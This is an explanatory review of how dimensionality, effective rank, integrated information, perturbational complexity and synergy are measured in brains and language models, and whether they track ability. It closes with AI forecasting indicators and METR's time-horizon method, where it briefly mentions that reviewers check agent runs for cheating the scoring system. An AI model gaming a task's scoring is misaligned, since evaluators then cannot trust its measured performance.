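Suppose the activity of three neurons has variances of 4, 1 and 1 along its three principal components. The participation ratio is the square of the variances' sum divided by the sum of their squares, or (4 + 1 + 1)² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. It would be 3 if the variances were equal, and 1 if all the variance lay along one component.

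In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025), Chun, Canatar and colleagues point out that a strict count of directions rises by one whenever a new direction has any variance at all, while the participation ratio hardly changes if that variance is tiny. They also cite evidence that when the ratio is 10, for example, the ten largest components typically hold 70 to 80% of the variance. In the example with three neurons, the two largest hold 83%.

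Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2025) emphasise in *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* that even weak correlations can keep the participation ratio far below the number of neurons. In the simplest case, where *N* neurons have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the participation ratio is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*²). With a correlation of 0.05, 10,000 neurons have a participation ratio of 385, and increasing the number of neurons to a million raises it only to 400.

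### Simple tasks produce simple activity

When neuroscientists record hundreds of neurons in an animal doing a well-controlled task, they usually find that far fewer dimensions capture most of the variance in the neurons' activity. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, argue that this low dimensionality often reflects the task more than the brain.

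Gao and Ganguli give the example of a monkey that reaches in different directions. Once researchers average the neural activity over repeated reaches, it varies only with the angle of the reach and the time since it began. It changes smoothly with both, so reaches at nearly the same angle produce nearly the same activity. Suppose the activity changes substantially only when the angle shifts by 90 degrees or 0.2 seconds pass. A full circle contains four such steps, and so does a reach that lasts 0.8 seconds, so there can be roughly 4 × 4 = 16 distinct patterns. Gao and Ganguli call this number the neuronal task complexity, and they proved that the dimensionality of the averaged activity can't exceed it. Recording more of the motor cortex's millions of neurons would not raise this limit.

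Recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions supported this explanation. They also supported the prediction that the number of neurons needed to measure the activity accurately grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity. So researchers who want to see richer activity should give animals harder tasks before they record more neurons. Low dimensionality during a simple task is also weak evidence about what an animal can do, since a mouse and a monkey pressing the same lever might have equally low-dimensional activity.

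### Ten thousand neurons and 2,800 images

In 2019, Stringer and colleagues published recordings from about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. According to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, which reanalyses the data, the responses to 2,800 natural images had on the order of a thousand dimensions. The researchers showed the mice each image at least twice and counted only variation in the responses that recurred when the image was repeated, so random noise can't explain the result.

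The variance fell roughly as 1/*n*, so the second component had about half the variance of the first and the hundredth had about a hundredth of it. With such a long tail, the number of dimensions depends heavily on how they are counted. If the variance fell exactly as 1/*n* over 2,800 components, the participation ratio would be only 44. The first 44 components would hold about half of the variance, and it would take about 510 to reach 80%. A participation ratio of 44 and a count of a thousand dimensions could therefore both be correct for the same neurons.

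These recordings don't contradict Gao and Ganguli, because the 2,800 images differ from one another in many more ways than a few arm movements do. When the mice saw only 32 images, the dimensionality was about 30.

Other researchers dispute how long the tail is. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) uses new statistical tools and finds that the variance follows one power law for the early components and a steeper one for the later ones. That makes the activity "substantially lower-dimensional" than the 1/*n* rule implies. The leading components were also easier to understand than single neurons, and models predicted them more than 25% better. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports a decline close to 1/*n* in monkeys, but from only 166 neurons, too few to settle the dispute.

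### Separating inputs and generalising

High-dimensional activity makes it easier to tell inputs apart. For example, one neuron might respond to pictures of animals with an activity of +1 and to pictures of objects with −1, while a second responds to large things with +1 and to small ones with −1. The four kinds of picture then form the corners of a square. A third neuron that adds up weighted signals from these two can divide the square only with a straight line. It can pick out animals, or large things, but it can't group large animals with small objects, because they sit at opposite corners.

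A third neuron that is active for exactly those two kinds solves the problem. The four points now form a pyramid with equal sides, the participation ratio rises from 2 to 3, and a plane can separate any group of the points from the rest.

The extra dimension makes it harder to generalise to new cases. Suppose the downstream neuron has learned to distinguish animals from objects using examples of large animals, small animals and large objects. On the square it will also classify small objects correctly, because they lie on the same side as large objects. In the pyramid every corner is equally far from every other, so a small object is as close to the animals as it is to a large object, and the earlier examples don't help the neuron classify it. Mato and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which high-dimensional activity lets a simple readout produce many different responses, while low-dimensional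 activity generalises better.

One explanation of the 1/*n* pattern in the visual cortex is that it best balances high dimensionality against smoothness. If the variance fell much more slowly, fine details would dominate the response, and two almost identical images could produce very different activity. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, describe 1/*n* as a proposed upper limit on the dimensionality of activity that changes smoothly with the image.

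Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, reject this explanation. They prove that a large population can represent its input well even when its activity is very sensitive to small changes. They argue that the 1/*n* pattern arises because it best balances neurons' energy use against how efficiently they encode information. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* summarises the view of other researchers that the visual system discards dimensions from one stage to the next until only a few remain to guide behaviour. Researchers therefore do not agree that a more capable visual cortex should have higher-dimensional activity.

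### Small samples hide dimensions

The figure of about 30 dimensions for 32 images comes from the number of images. After researchers subtract the average response, the responses to 32 images can vary in at most 31 directions, whatever brain produced them. Likewise, a recording of 100 neurons can't show more than 100 dimensions.

The participation ratio is too low well before it reaches these limits. Chun and colleagues found that if researchers record *Q* neurons while showing *P* stimuli, the measured value is approximately given by

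1 / measured ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/true

The term 1/*P* appears because the calculation in effect compares each stimulus's response with every response, including itself. The more alike the responses are on average, the lower the participation ratio. Each response is identical to itself, and these self-comparisons make up one in *P* of the total, so they matter most when there are few stimuli. Comparing each neuron with itself adds the term 1/*Q* in the same way. The table applies the formula to two populations, one with 50 true dimensions and one with 1,000.

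| True dimensionality | Measured with 100 neurons, 200 images | With 1,000 neurons, 200 images | With 10,000 neurons, 2,800 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 29 | 38 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 143 | 686 |

In the smallest recording, a twentyfold difference looks little more than twofold. Comparing animals by published figures is therefore risky unless the recordings are similar in size. The formula is an approximation that assumes large numbers and responses of similar overall strength, but the bias doesn't depend on those assumptions.

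Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator leaves out the self-comparisons by averaging only over distinct stimuli and distinct neurons. To remove noise, it multiplies responses from one showing of the stimuli by responses from a second, so fluctuations unrelated between the two average out. On simulated data with 50 true dimensions, the estimator gave about 50 across a wide range of sample sizes. It was also the least sensitive to sample size of the methods the team compared on recordings from mice, macaques and humans.

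They also applied it to Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Researchers can read out all 4,096 values that describe a token in each layer of this model, so they only had to correct for the limited number of sentences. Dimensionality rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The uncorrected method showed the same overall pattern but gave much too low values.

The correction estimates how many dimensions researchers would find with more stimuli of the same kind and more neurons like the ones they recorded. It can't reveal dimensions that would appear only in a different task, so Gao and Ganguli's limit still applies.

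### Do better networks have higher-dimensional activity?

Elmoznino and Bonner provide the best evidence that high dimensionality is useful. They measured the participation ratio in 568 layers of image-recognition networks, using 10,000 photographs. They also tested how well each layer's activity predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a region that helps to recognise objects. Layers with higher-dimensional activity predicted the responses to new images better. This held even among copies of the same layer from differently trained networks, which all have the same number of units, so the unit count can't explain the difference. Brain scans of people gave a similar result, but recordings from the macaques' primary visual cortex did not.

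Elmoznino and Bonner also tested the networks on learning, which is a cognitive ability, unlike predicting a monkey's brain activity. They gave each network 50 images from each of 50 unfamiliar categories, then assigned each new image to the category whose average activity was closest to the activity that image produced. Networks with higher-dimensional activity classified the new images more accurately. This supports the idea that extra dimensions help a network with tasks it was not trained for. Doing well on such tasks is closer to the variety that cognitive complexity requires than a high score on one fixed task.

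Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, examined 516 stages of 32 networks with more varied designs and found no strong link between dimensionality and the prediction of brain responses. Their theory explains why a link need not exist. How well a network predicts the brain depends on how its variance is spread over its components and on whether those components align with the brain's responses, so a network could have a thousand dimensions that are irrelevant to what the neurons encode.

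To separate the two influences, they combined the variances from a trained network with the directions from an untrained one, and vice versa. For the IT cortex, the trained network's directions gave low errors with either set of variances. Training had improved the network mainly by changing which features it represented rather than how many.

The two teams' results differ partly because they processed the activity differently. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each feature over all positions in the image before measuring dimensionality, whereas Canatar and colleagues kept every position. When Canatar and colleagues averaged too, they found a fairly strong link in the IT cortex. But the averaged activity generally predicted the brain less well, which suggests that averaging discarded useful information. Elmoznino and Bonner reply to a similar negative result by warning against comparing networks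 of very different designs, because the design can change the dimensionality. This defence is fair, but it gives dimensionality the same weakness as an element count, because each family of networks has its own offset.

### Effective rank in 108 language models

In language models, researchers often use another graded count called *effective rank*. It starts from the singular values of a table of numbers, which measure how much the table stretches its inputs in different directions. If *p* is each singular value's share of their total, then

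effective rank = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

For a table of activity, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 therefore give singular values in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1, with shares of ½, ¼ and ¼. The effective rank is 2.8, compared with a participation ratio of 2 for the same three neurons.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models based on the open OLMo design. They varied the models' size, the amount of training text and settings such as the batch size (the number of text samples used for each adjustment of the weights). They mostly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the table of weights that converts a model's final activity into a score for every possible next token. Although this measures weights, it shows how many directions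 of activity the model can use to choose a token.

The best models often had a high effective rank, but some models with a high rank did badly. Among the models with 4 million parameters, several with nearly the same loss differed eightfold in effective rank. Larger batches consistently raised the rank without reliably improving performance, so a model trained on little text in large batches could have a high rank and still perform poorly. Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the final layer's activity directly. Its effective rank varied little between training settings and did not predict performance either.

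Some small Pythia models get worse late in training, and earlier researchers blamed this on low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model of the same size under the same conditions, and neither its rank nor its performance collapsed. Another version, trained on less text with smaller batches, ended up with a low rank but did not get worse, so low rank alone is not enough to cause the decline. Low rank did matter for compression, since the models with the lowest ranks lost the most performance when the researchers rounded their weights.

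All 108 models had at most 75 million parameters (not counting the token tables), so larger models might behave differently. But the experiment is a stronger test than a comparison of published models, because the researchers changed the training settings themselves. They recommend using such measures to understand how training is going, and comparing the measures only between models trained in matching ways.

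### Why noise scores high, and how to count only what matters

The participation ratio measures only how evenly variance is spread across directions, so it can be high even when the units do nothing useful. If each of 1,000 units produces independent random numbers with the same variance, every direction has the same variance and the ratio is 1,000, the highest possible.

A little noise in each neuron can also greatly inflate the measured number of dimensions. Suppose 10,000 neurons carry a signal with ten dimensions, each with a variance of 100, and every neuron adds independent noise with a variance of 1. The participation ratio of the signal alone is 10, but with the noise it is about 1,080. Showing each stimulus twice, as Stringer's team did, helps to remove this noise. Repetition wouldn't reveal that a network gave every image its own random but fixed pattern, because those patterns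 would repeat exactly.

One way round this is to count only the dimensions that help to predict something of interest. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, do this with pairs of measurements, such as the state of a system now and its state later:

1. They train two networks, each of which compresses one of the measurements into *k* numbers.
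2. A third, small network uses both compressed versions to judge whether the measurements belong together.
3. From its success they estimate the mutual information, which is how many bits each measurement reveals about the other.
4. They increase *k* until the mutual information stops rising. The smallest sufficient *k* is the task-relevant dimensionality.

In one test, four hidden variables determined 500 observed ones. The method correctly gave four, even when added noise lowered the mutual information. Two standard methods for estimating dimensionality gave answers closer to the number of observed variables as noise increased. To avoid trying many values of *k*, Gulati and colleagues can also train once with a large *k* and calculate a participation ratio from how the two compressed versions vary together. The method fails if there is too little data or if each dimension carries too little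 information. Besides simulated data, they have tried the method on physical systems such as videos of swinging pendulums, where it recovered the number of variables needed to describe the motion.

Task-relevant dimensionality handles noise better than the ordinary participation ratio, but it doesn't measure how hard a task is. Whether White can force a win from a given chess position is a yes-or-no question, so one dimension can hold the answer, however much calculation it takes to find.

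## Does integration between parts track cognitive ability?

The cerebellum holds about 80% of a person's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious and can often talk and reason, though almost always with difficulty. If so many neurons can be missing, ability may depend less on how many parts a brain has than on how they work together. Researchers have proposed several measures of this integration. One separates conscious from unconscious people very well. But nobody has shown that any of them ranks brains or AI models by ability, and one gives enormous scores to circuits that can do almost nothing.

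### People born without a cerebellum

Cerebellar agenesis, the complete or nearly complete absence of the cerebellum from birth, is extremely rare. Many people with it die young, so researchers know of only a few living cases. Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues review these cases in *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* (2022), and the table lists three of them. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes the patients aged 26 and 61.

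| Patient | Movement and speech | Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man, 22 | Unsteady movement | Typical development |
| Woman, 58 | No symptoms reported | No intellectual disability |
| Woman, 26 | Poor coordination, slurred speech | Mild impairment |
| Man, 48 | Unsteady walk, poor control of the eyes | Poor planning, flexibility and attention |
| Man, 61 | Unsteady movement, slurred speech | Severe impairment |

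Even the cases that look mild may be more serious. ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years without knowing* quotes the case report of a Chinese woman who had only modest problems as an adult. She could not stand unaided until she was four or walk unaided until she was seven, and nobody could understand her speech until she was six. *Small but Mighty*, a review of misunderstandings about the cerebellum, calls the idea that people can function normally without one a "neuromyth". According to the review, every well-studied case showed problems with both movement and thinking.

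Some of these impairments may have other causes. The Chinese woman never went to school. A girl whom Costanzo and colleagues followed for ten years declined markedly in adolescence, but she also had epilepsy and a malformed cortex. The two patients in the 2016 report are more informative, because the brain above the cerebellum looked normal on their scans and both had cognitive impairments. The cerebellum therefore probably contributes to thinking, but losing it does far less harm than one would expect from losing four-fifths of the brain's neurons.

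The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi thinks wiring explains why consciousness survives the loss of the cerebellum. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, an exchange published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Tononi points out that the cerebellum's basic modules lack sideways connections to one another. Each module can do its own work, but the cerebellum can do little to combine the results. The cortex is full of such connections, and removing it eliminates consciousness.

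### Neural complexity

In 1994 Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure called *neural complexity*. It is high when the parts of a system differ from one another but still share information. To calculate it for *n* units, one takes a group of *k* units and works out the mutual information, in bits, between the group and all the other units. One averages this over every possible group of *k* units, then adds up the averages for every group size up to half the system:

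neural complexity = Σ (average mutual information between a group of *k* units and the rest), for *k* = 1 to *n*/2

The table compares three hypothetical systems of eight units, in which each unit is on half the time. In one, the units are independent. In another, they are uniform, so all eight are always in the same state. The last has four independent pairs, and the two units in each pair are always in the same state.

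| Group size | Independent | Uniform | Four pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.29 |
| Total (bits) | 0 | 4 | 7.14 |

Independent units share no information. In the uniform system, the state of any group determines the state of all the other units, but that is only one bit. In the paired system, a group shares one bit with the rest for each pair split between them, so larger groups usually share more. The gap between the uniform and paired systems widens as they grow. With 100 units, the uniform system scores 50 bits and the paired one about 854.

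The example also shows two weaknesses of neural complexity as a measure. It can be high in a system that isn't integrated as a whole, since the paired system has the highest score even though its pairs are independent of one another. It also rises steeply with the number of units, because adding more identical pairs increases it. Anyone who used it to compare brains of different sizes would partly be counting elements again.

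### Φ and the conscious grid

Tononi later developed integrated information theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information and measures it with a quantity called Φ (phi). The neuroscientist Christof Koch has called it the only really promising fundamental theory of consciousness.

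Φ depends on the weakest link in a system instead of an average. There are several versions, and Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, explains an early one:

1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Set A to random values, leave B in its actual state, and let the system take one step. The more B's next state varies, the more A influences B. The entropy of that state gives the influence in bits.
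3. Measure B's influence on A in the same way and add the two together.
4. Repeat this for every possible division. Φ is the total influence at the weakest division, meaning the one where the total is smallest relative to the size of the smaller part.

If each unit in the paired system influences only its partner, dividing the system between pairs cuts no links, so its Φ is zero.

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. A system of *n* units can be split in two in 2^(*n*−1) − 1 ways, or 127 for eight units and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100. Aaronson suspects that even approximating Φ well is infeasible for large systems. Researchers also don't know the brain's full wiring, or whether to describe a neuron by its spikes, its firing rate or its internal chemistry.

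Aaronson's main objection is that very simple systems can have an enormous Φ. He describes a system that takes a list of numbers, uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and outputs the polynomial's value at the same number of points. Every group of outputs then depends as strongly as possible on every group of inputs. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, which he thinks existing computers could handle, a version of this system would have a higher Φ than any plausible value for the human brain, even though it does nothing intelligent. CD and DVD players use polynomials this way to correct errors.

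The original system had no definite Φ because all its divisions tied for weakest. The formula gave the enormous value only after Aaronson made the outputs repeat one another, which halved the integration. He considers this a sign that the definition is fragile.

In his reply, Tononi accepted the conclusion and added that even a flat square grid of exclusive-or gates would be conscious. An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. By Aaronson's estimate, the Φ of such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, so a large enough grid could have a higher Φ than any brain. If the same gates are arranged in a line, Φ stays tiny however many there are.

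Tononi argued that intuitions about whether a grid of switches is conscious are no more reliable than the old intuition that the Sun goes round the Earth. He said a theory should instead fit established facts about the brain, such as the cerebellum's small role in consciousness. Aaronson replied that if common opinion is enough to establish that the cerebellum isn't conscious, it is enough to establish the same about the grid. This is a strong reply, because nobody can check either claim directly. Pautz (2018) lists Aaronson's objection among the theory's problems.

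The grid is a clear counterexample to using Φ as a measure of ability, whoever is right about consciousness, because both sides agree on what the grid does. The theory also requires physical integration, not just the right behaviour, so two machines could give the same answer to every question and have very different values of Φ. A chip that runs an AI model might score low however good the model's answers are.

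### The perturbational complexity index

Marcello Massimini, Adenauer Casali and colleagues found a more practical approach, which they published in 2013. They disturb the brain and measure how complicated its response is. The result is the *perturbational complexity index* (PCI):

1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex, while electrodes on the scalp record the electrical response. The researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the recordings, which removes much of the background activity.
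2. From the recordings, they estimate the activity at many places on the cortex.
3. They make a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the pulse caused a statistically significant response there and 0 if it did not.
4. They compress the table with an algorithm like those that shrink computer files, and correct for the share of ones.

The formula is

PCI = *c* × log₂ *L* / (*L* × *H*)

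Here *c* is the number of distinct patterns the algorithm finds, *L* is the number of entries in the table, and *H* is the entropy per entry, which depends on the share of ones. A random table would score about 1.

The index is low if the response stays in one place, because most of the table is then empty, or if the whole cortex responds in unison, because the rows are then copies of one another. It is high only if the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. The same combination produces high neural complexity, but the pulse lets researchers ignore activity that merely happens to be varied.

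In the 2013 study, healthy people scored between 0.44 and 0.67 when awake and between 0.12 and 0.31 in deep sleep or under one of several anaesthetics. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested a reference group of 150 people, including healthy volunteers and people with brain injuries who could communicate. A threshold of 0.31 separated every conscious case from every unconscious one, partly because the researchers had chosen the threshold using the same people.

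They then applied the threshold to patients who could not communicate reliably. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 (95%) scored above it. So did 9 of 43 patients who showed no signs of awareness. These nine may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have misclassified them.

All this evidence concerns consciousness, not cognitive ability. Most minimally conscious patients score above the threshold, as healthy adults do, even though they may be able to do little more than follow a moving object with their eyes. Dreaming people also score high, although they can't carry out any task a researcher gives them. Nothing in the validation implies that a mathematician should score higher than anyone else who is awake, or that a higher-scoring species is cleverer than a lower-scoring one.

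### Synergy and redundancy

Integration can mean that parts hold the same information or that they combine different information. Only the second is *synergy*, which is information available only when two or more parts are observed together. Information that each part provides on its own is *redundant*, and information that only one part provides is *unique*. Depth perception is partly synergistic because the brain judges depth by comparing the slightly different views from the two eyes. Colour is mostly redundant because either eye can see it.

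The exclusive-or gate is a pure example of synergy. Suppose its inputs, X and Y, are two fair coin tosses, and its output, Z, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither X nor Y alone helps predict Z, but together they determine it. The two inputs therefore jointly provide one bit of information about Z, all of it synergistic.

In general, the information that X and Y provide about Z has four components:

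total information = redundancy + unique to X + unique to Y + synergy

Standard information theory gives only three equations for these four quantities, so researchers have to add a definition of one of them. They commonly set redundancy equal to the information from the less informative source. Synergy is then the total information minus the information from the more informative source. The table applies this rule to three cases.

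| How Z depends on X and Y | X alone | Y alone | Both | Redundancy | Synergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, Y and Z are always equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Z is 1 if X and Y differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z is 1 if X and Y are both 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The measured synergy depends on the definition, even for systems this small. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) work through the case in the last row with another definition, which counts only information that reveals nothing about X or Y individually, and get 0.31 bits instead of 0.50. Several properties that researchers want from a definition are incompatible, so no definition is best for every purpose.

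### Human and macaque brains

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022), measured synergy in brain scans of 100 people at rest. They divided each brain into 232 regions and examined all 26,796 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much information the two regions' activity at one moment gave about their activity a little later, and how much of that information was redundant and how much was synergistic.

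Regions for sight, hearing and movement had relatively high redundancy. Synergy was more prominent in regions that other studies have linked to memory, social thinking and the control of attention. This fits the idea that the senses depend on reliable copies of a signal, while complex thought depends on combining signals.

Luppi and colleagues compared the human scans with 19 scans of 10 awake macaques. Synergy made up a larger share of the total information in humans (p < 0.001), while redundancy's share was about the same. The biggest contrast was in the prefrontal cortex, which was among the most synergistic regions in humans but mostly redundant in macaques. Regions that have expanded more in humans than in chimpanzees also tended to be more synergistic, but the correlation was only moderate, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.48 in one version.

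The human scans recorded brain activity every 0.72 seconds and the macaque scans every 2.6 seconds, which could have affected the comparison. So Luppi and colleagues simulated human scans at the slower rate, and synergy in the human brains was still higher than in the macaques. It was also higher when they included only the 28 people whose brain regions were about as strongly correlated overall as those of the macaques.

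These checks make it likely that the difference between the species is real, but they don't show that synergy explains the difference in ability. With only two species, any quantity that is higher in humans ranks them correctly, including the number of cortical neurons. A better test would include animals that do better than their neuron counts suggest, such as lemurs, which match monkeys on several kinds of task. The scans are also coarse, since each cortical region in the human data contains an average of about 80 million neurons. And everyone was resting, so the study can't show whether people with more synergy do better on a task.

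### Synergy in language models

In January 2026, several members of the same group applied the method to language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues). They gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to short stories, and each model wrote 100-token answers. The researchers recorded how active each attention head was at each token, then calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads. In the DeepSeek model, they used experts instead of heads.

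They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. In every family, the heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, while those near the input and output were mostly redundant. To test whether training creates this pattern, they examined saved copies of the Pythia model with about a billion parameters. The pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually as the model learned.

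They then interfered with the models:

- Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order.
- Adding random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, much more than adding it to randomly chosen heads. Adding noise to the most redundant heads did the least harm.
- With reinforcement learning on MATH problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved more when the researchers trained only the more synergistic half of its heads than when they trained the redundant half or a random half. When the model instead learned from worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

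The researchers ran each version of the reinforcement learning experiment five times. They report effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread among runs. For synergistic heads, *g* was about 5.0 compared with redundant heads and 1.4 compared with random ones. Both are large by the usual standards, but a small improvement can produce a large *g* if the runs are very consistent. With a typical spread of half a percentage point, a *g* of 5.0 would mean a gain of only 2.5 points. For the comparison with random heads, the usual approximation with five runs per version gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 2.8, so that advantage could be very small.

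These experiments are stronger evidence than the brain scans, because the researchers changed the models instead of only observing them. But the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, and damage there might reduce performance more for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing heads with high and low synergy within the same layer would help settle this. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that others have removed middle layers from language models with little loss of performance. They suggest that the tests in those studies didn't require much integration, which is plausible but needs a direct test.

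The researchers also reduced each attention head's output, a long list of numbers, to a single number for its overall size, so two outputs with opposite meanings can look identical. They did not examine the layers between the attention layers, which contain many of a model's parameters and probably many of its stored facts.

Another serious limitation of looking only at pairs is that it can miss synergy among three or more parts. Suppose three fair coins are tossed, and Z is 1 if an odd number land heads and 0 otherwise. All three coins together determine Z, but any two of them reveal nothing about it. A search for synergy in pairs would find none, although the whole relationship is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas explain that researchers accept this limitation because the number of components in a full decomposition grows so quickly that it is impractical for six or more parts. A language model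 can have hundreds of attention heads.

### Can synergy rank different systems?

The January study ranks heads only against others in the same model, so every model has a most synergistic quarter, however good it is at mathematics. The researchers also rescaled the ranks to the same range in every model before comparing them. Their results therefore can't show that more capable models have more synergy, and nobody has yet shown that ranking models by total synergy also ranks them by ability.

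Riedl and Rosas defend measuring synergy on other grounds. AI researchers often say that a model or a group of models is more than the sum of its parts, without specifying what would prove them wrong. Riedl and Rosas propose a test: behaviour counts as emergent only if the parts together carry synergistic information about the outcome that matters. Simpler measures can't test this because they don't distinguish parts that cooperate from parts that duplicate one another. This is a good argument for measuring synergy, but it is about what kind of system something is, not how capable it is.

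They also acknowledge several difficulties. The theory doesn't specify whether the parts should be neurons, heads or whole layers, or over what period to look for synergy. Estimates of synergy need a lot of data and tend to be too high when data are scarce. A model can appear to have more synergy just because its parts vary more, so comparisons between models need to correct for this. Rosas is an author of both the January study and the study of humans and macaques, so confirmation by an independent group would be valuable.

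Some evidence from much simpler networks does link synergy to performance. In *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2026), Tolle, Luppi and colleagues studied reservoir computers, in which training adjusts only the output connections. They selected networks over many generations for how well the networks predicted a changing signal. Better prediction was associated with more emergence, a measure closely related to synergy. The study compared whole systems, as a proxy for ability requires, but each network had only one kind of task.

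Riedl and Rosas describe groups of ten AI agents in which every agent chose a number, trying to make the group's numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's choices and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted how well a group did. Groups succeeded when they had both, presumably because the agents had to take different roles while pursuing the same goal. If the same is true within a single model, a synergy score alone would be a poor guide to its ability.

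Riedl and Rosas suggest that synergy may be more useful for describing tasks. For example, a person might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance and the purpose of the trip point to the wrong answer when considered separately. The short distance suggests walking, and one has to combine it with the purpose to realise that the car has to come too. Riedl and Rosas predict that language models fail more often on tasks that require more of this combining, even when people find the tasks equally hard.

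They also predict that models that reason at length before answering need less synergy per token, because they can write down intermediate results instead of combining everything at once. Nobody has confirmed this yet. If it is right, a more capable reasoning model could have a lower synergy score than an ordinary model of the same size.

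## What should forecasters and evaluators measure instead of counts?

Forecasters and evaluators should mostly measure what AI models can do, by giving them tasks and tracking the results over time. Counts are still useful for estimating running costs, and evaluators can use training compute to pick out models that need a closer look before anyone can test them. But task results have serious faults as a measure too, because they depend on the choice of tasks, the tools a model may use and the money it may spend.

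### Four tests for an indicator

A good indicator of ability should pass four tests:

- Transfer: it predicts ability in model families that researchers did not use to fit it.
- Comparable units: the same difference on the scale means the same thing for any two models.
- Robustness: a developer can't easily change it without changing the model's ability.
- Access: people outside the company can obtain it.

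The table gives a rough verdict on each of the main candidates.

| Indicator | Transfer | Comparable units | Robustness | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | Good for stored facts, poor for skills | Fair | Poor | Open models only |
| Active parameters | Poor | Fair | Poor | Open models only |
| Training compute | Fair | Good | Fair | Rough estimates for closed models |
| Effective compute | Fair to good | Depends on the reference task | Fair | Needs developers' data |
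| Capability density | Poor, since it rates ability relative to size | Depends on the tests | Poor, since longer training raises it | Open models only |
| Learning coefficient, participation ratio, synergy | Not shown | Poor | Poor | Needs the weights |
| Benchmark indices | Good for similar tests | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Task-based measures | Good for similar work | Fair to good | Fair | Good, but expensive to run |

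Nothing in the table passes all four tests. Parameter counts are especially weak on robustness, because a developer could add a thousand experts that the router never selects, greatly raising the total without changing the model's behavior. Training compute is harder to inflate because it costs money, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. One commenter in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* mentions that compute data are limited for closed models, especially recent ones.

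Effective compute includes the gains from better algorithms, so it should work better than raw compute across generations of models. But those gains are hard to measure, because this requires finding how much less compute a new algorithm needs for the same performance. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) points out that "the same performance" is hard to define for models of very different ability, since no single benchmark compares them fairly.

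Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has truly comparable units. A degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but no scale of AI ability has points that always represent the same improvement. This is a good reason to be wary of claims that progress has doubled or stalled. It matters less for ranking models, which requires only their order.

### Time horizons

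METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a person, summarises a model's results as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled contractors attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
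2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring system.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve for the agent's chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write such a curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

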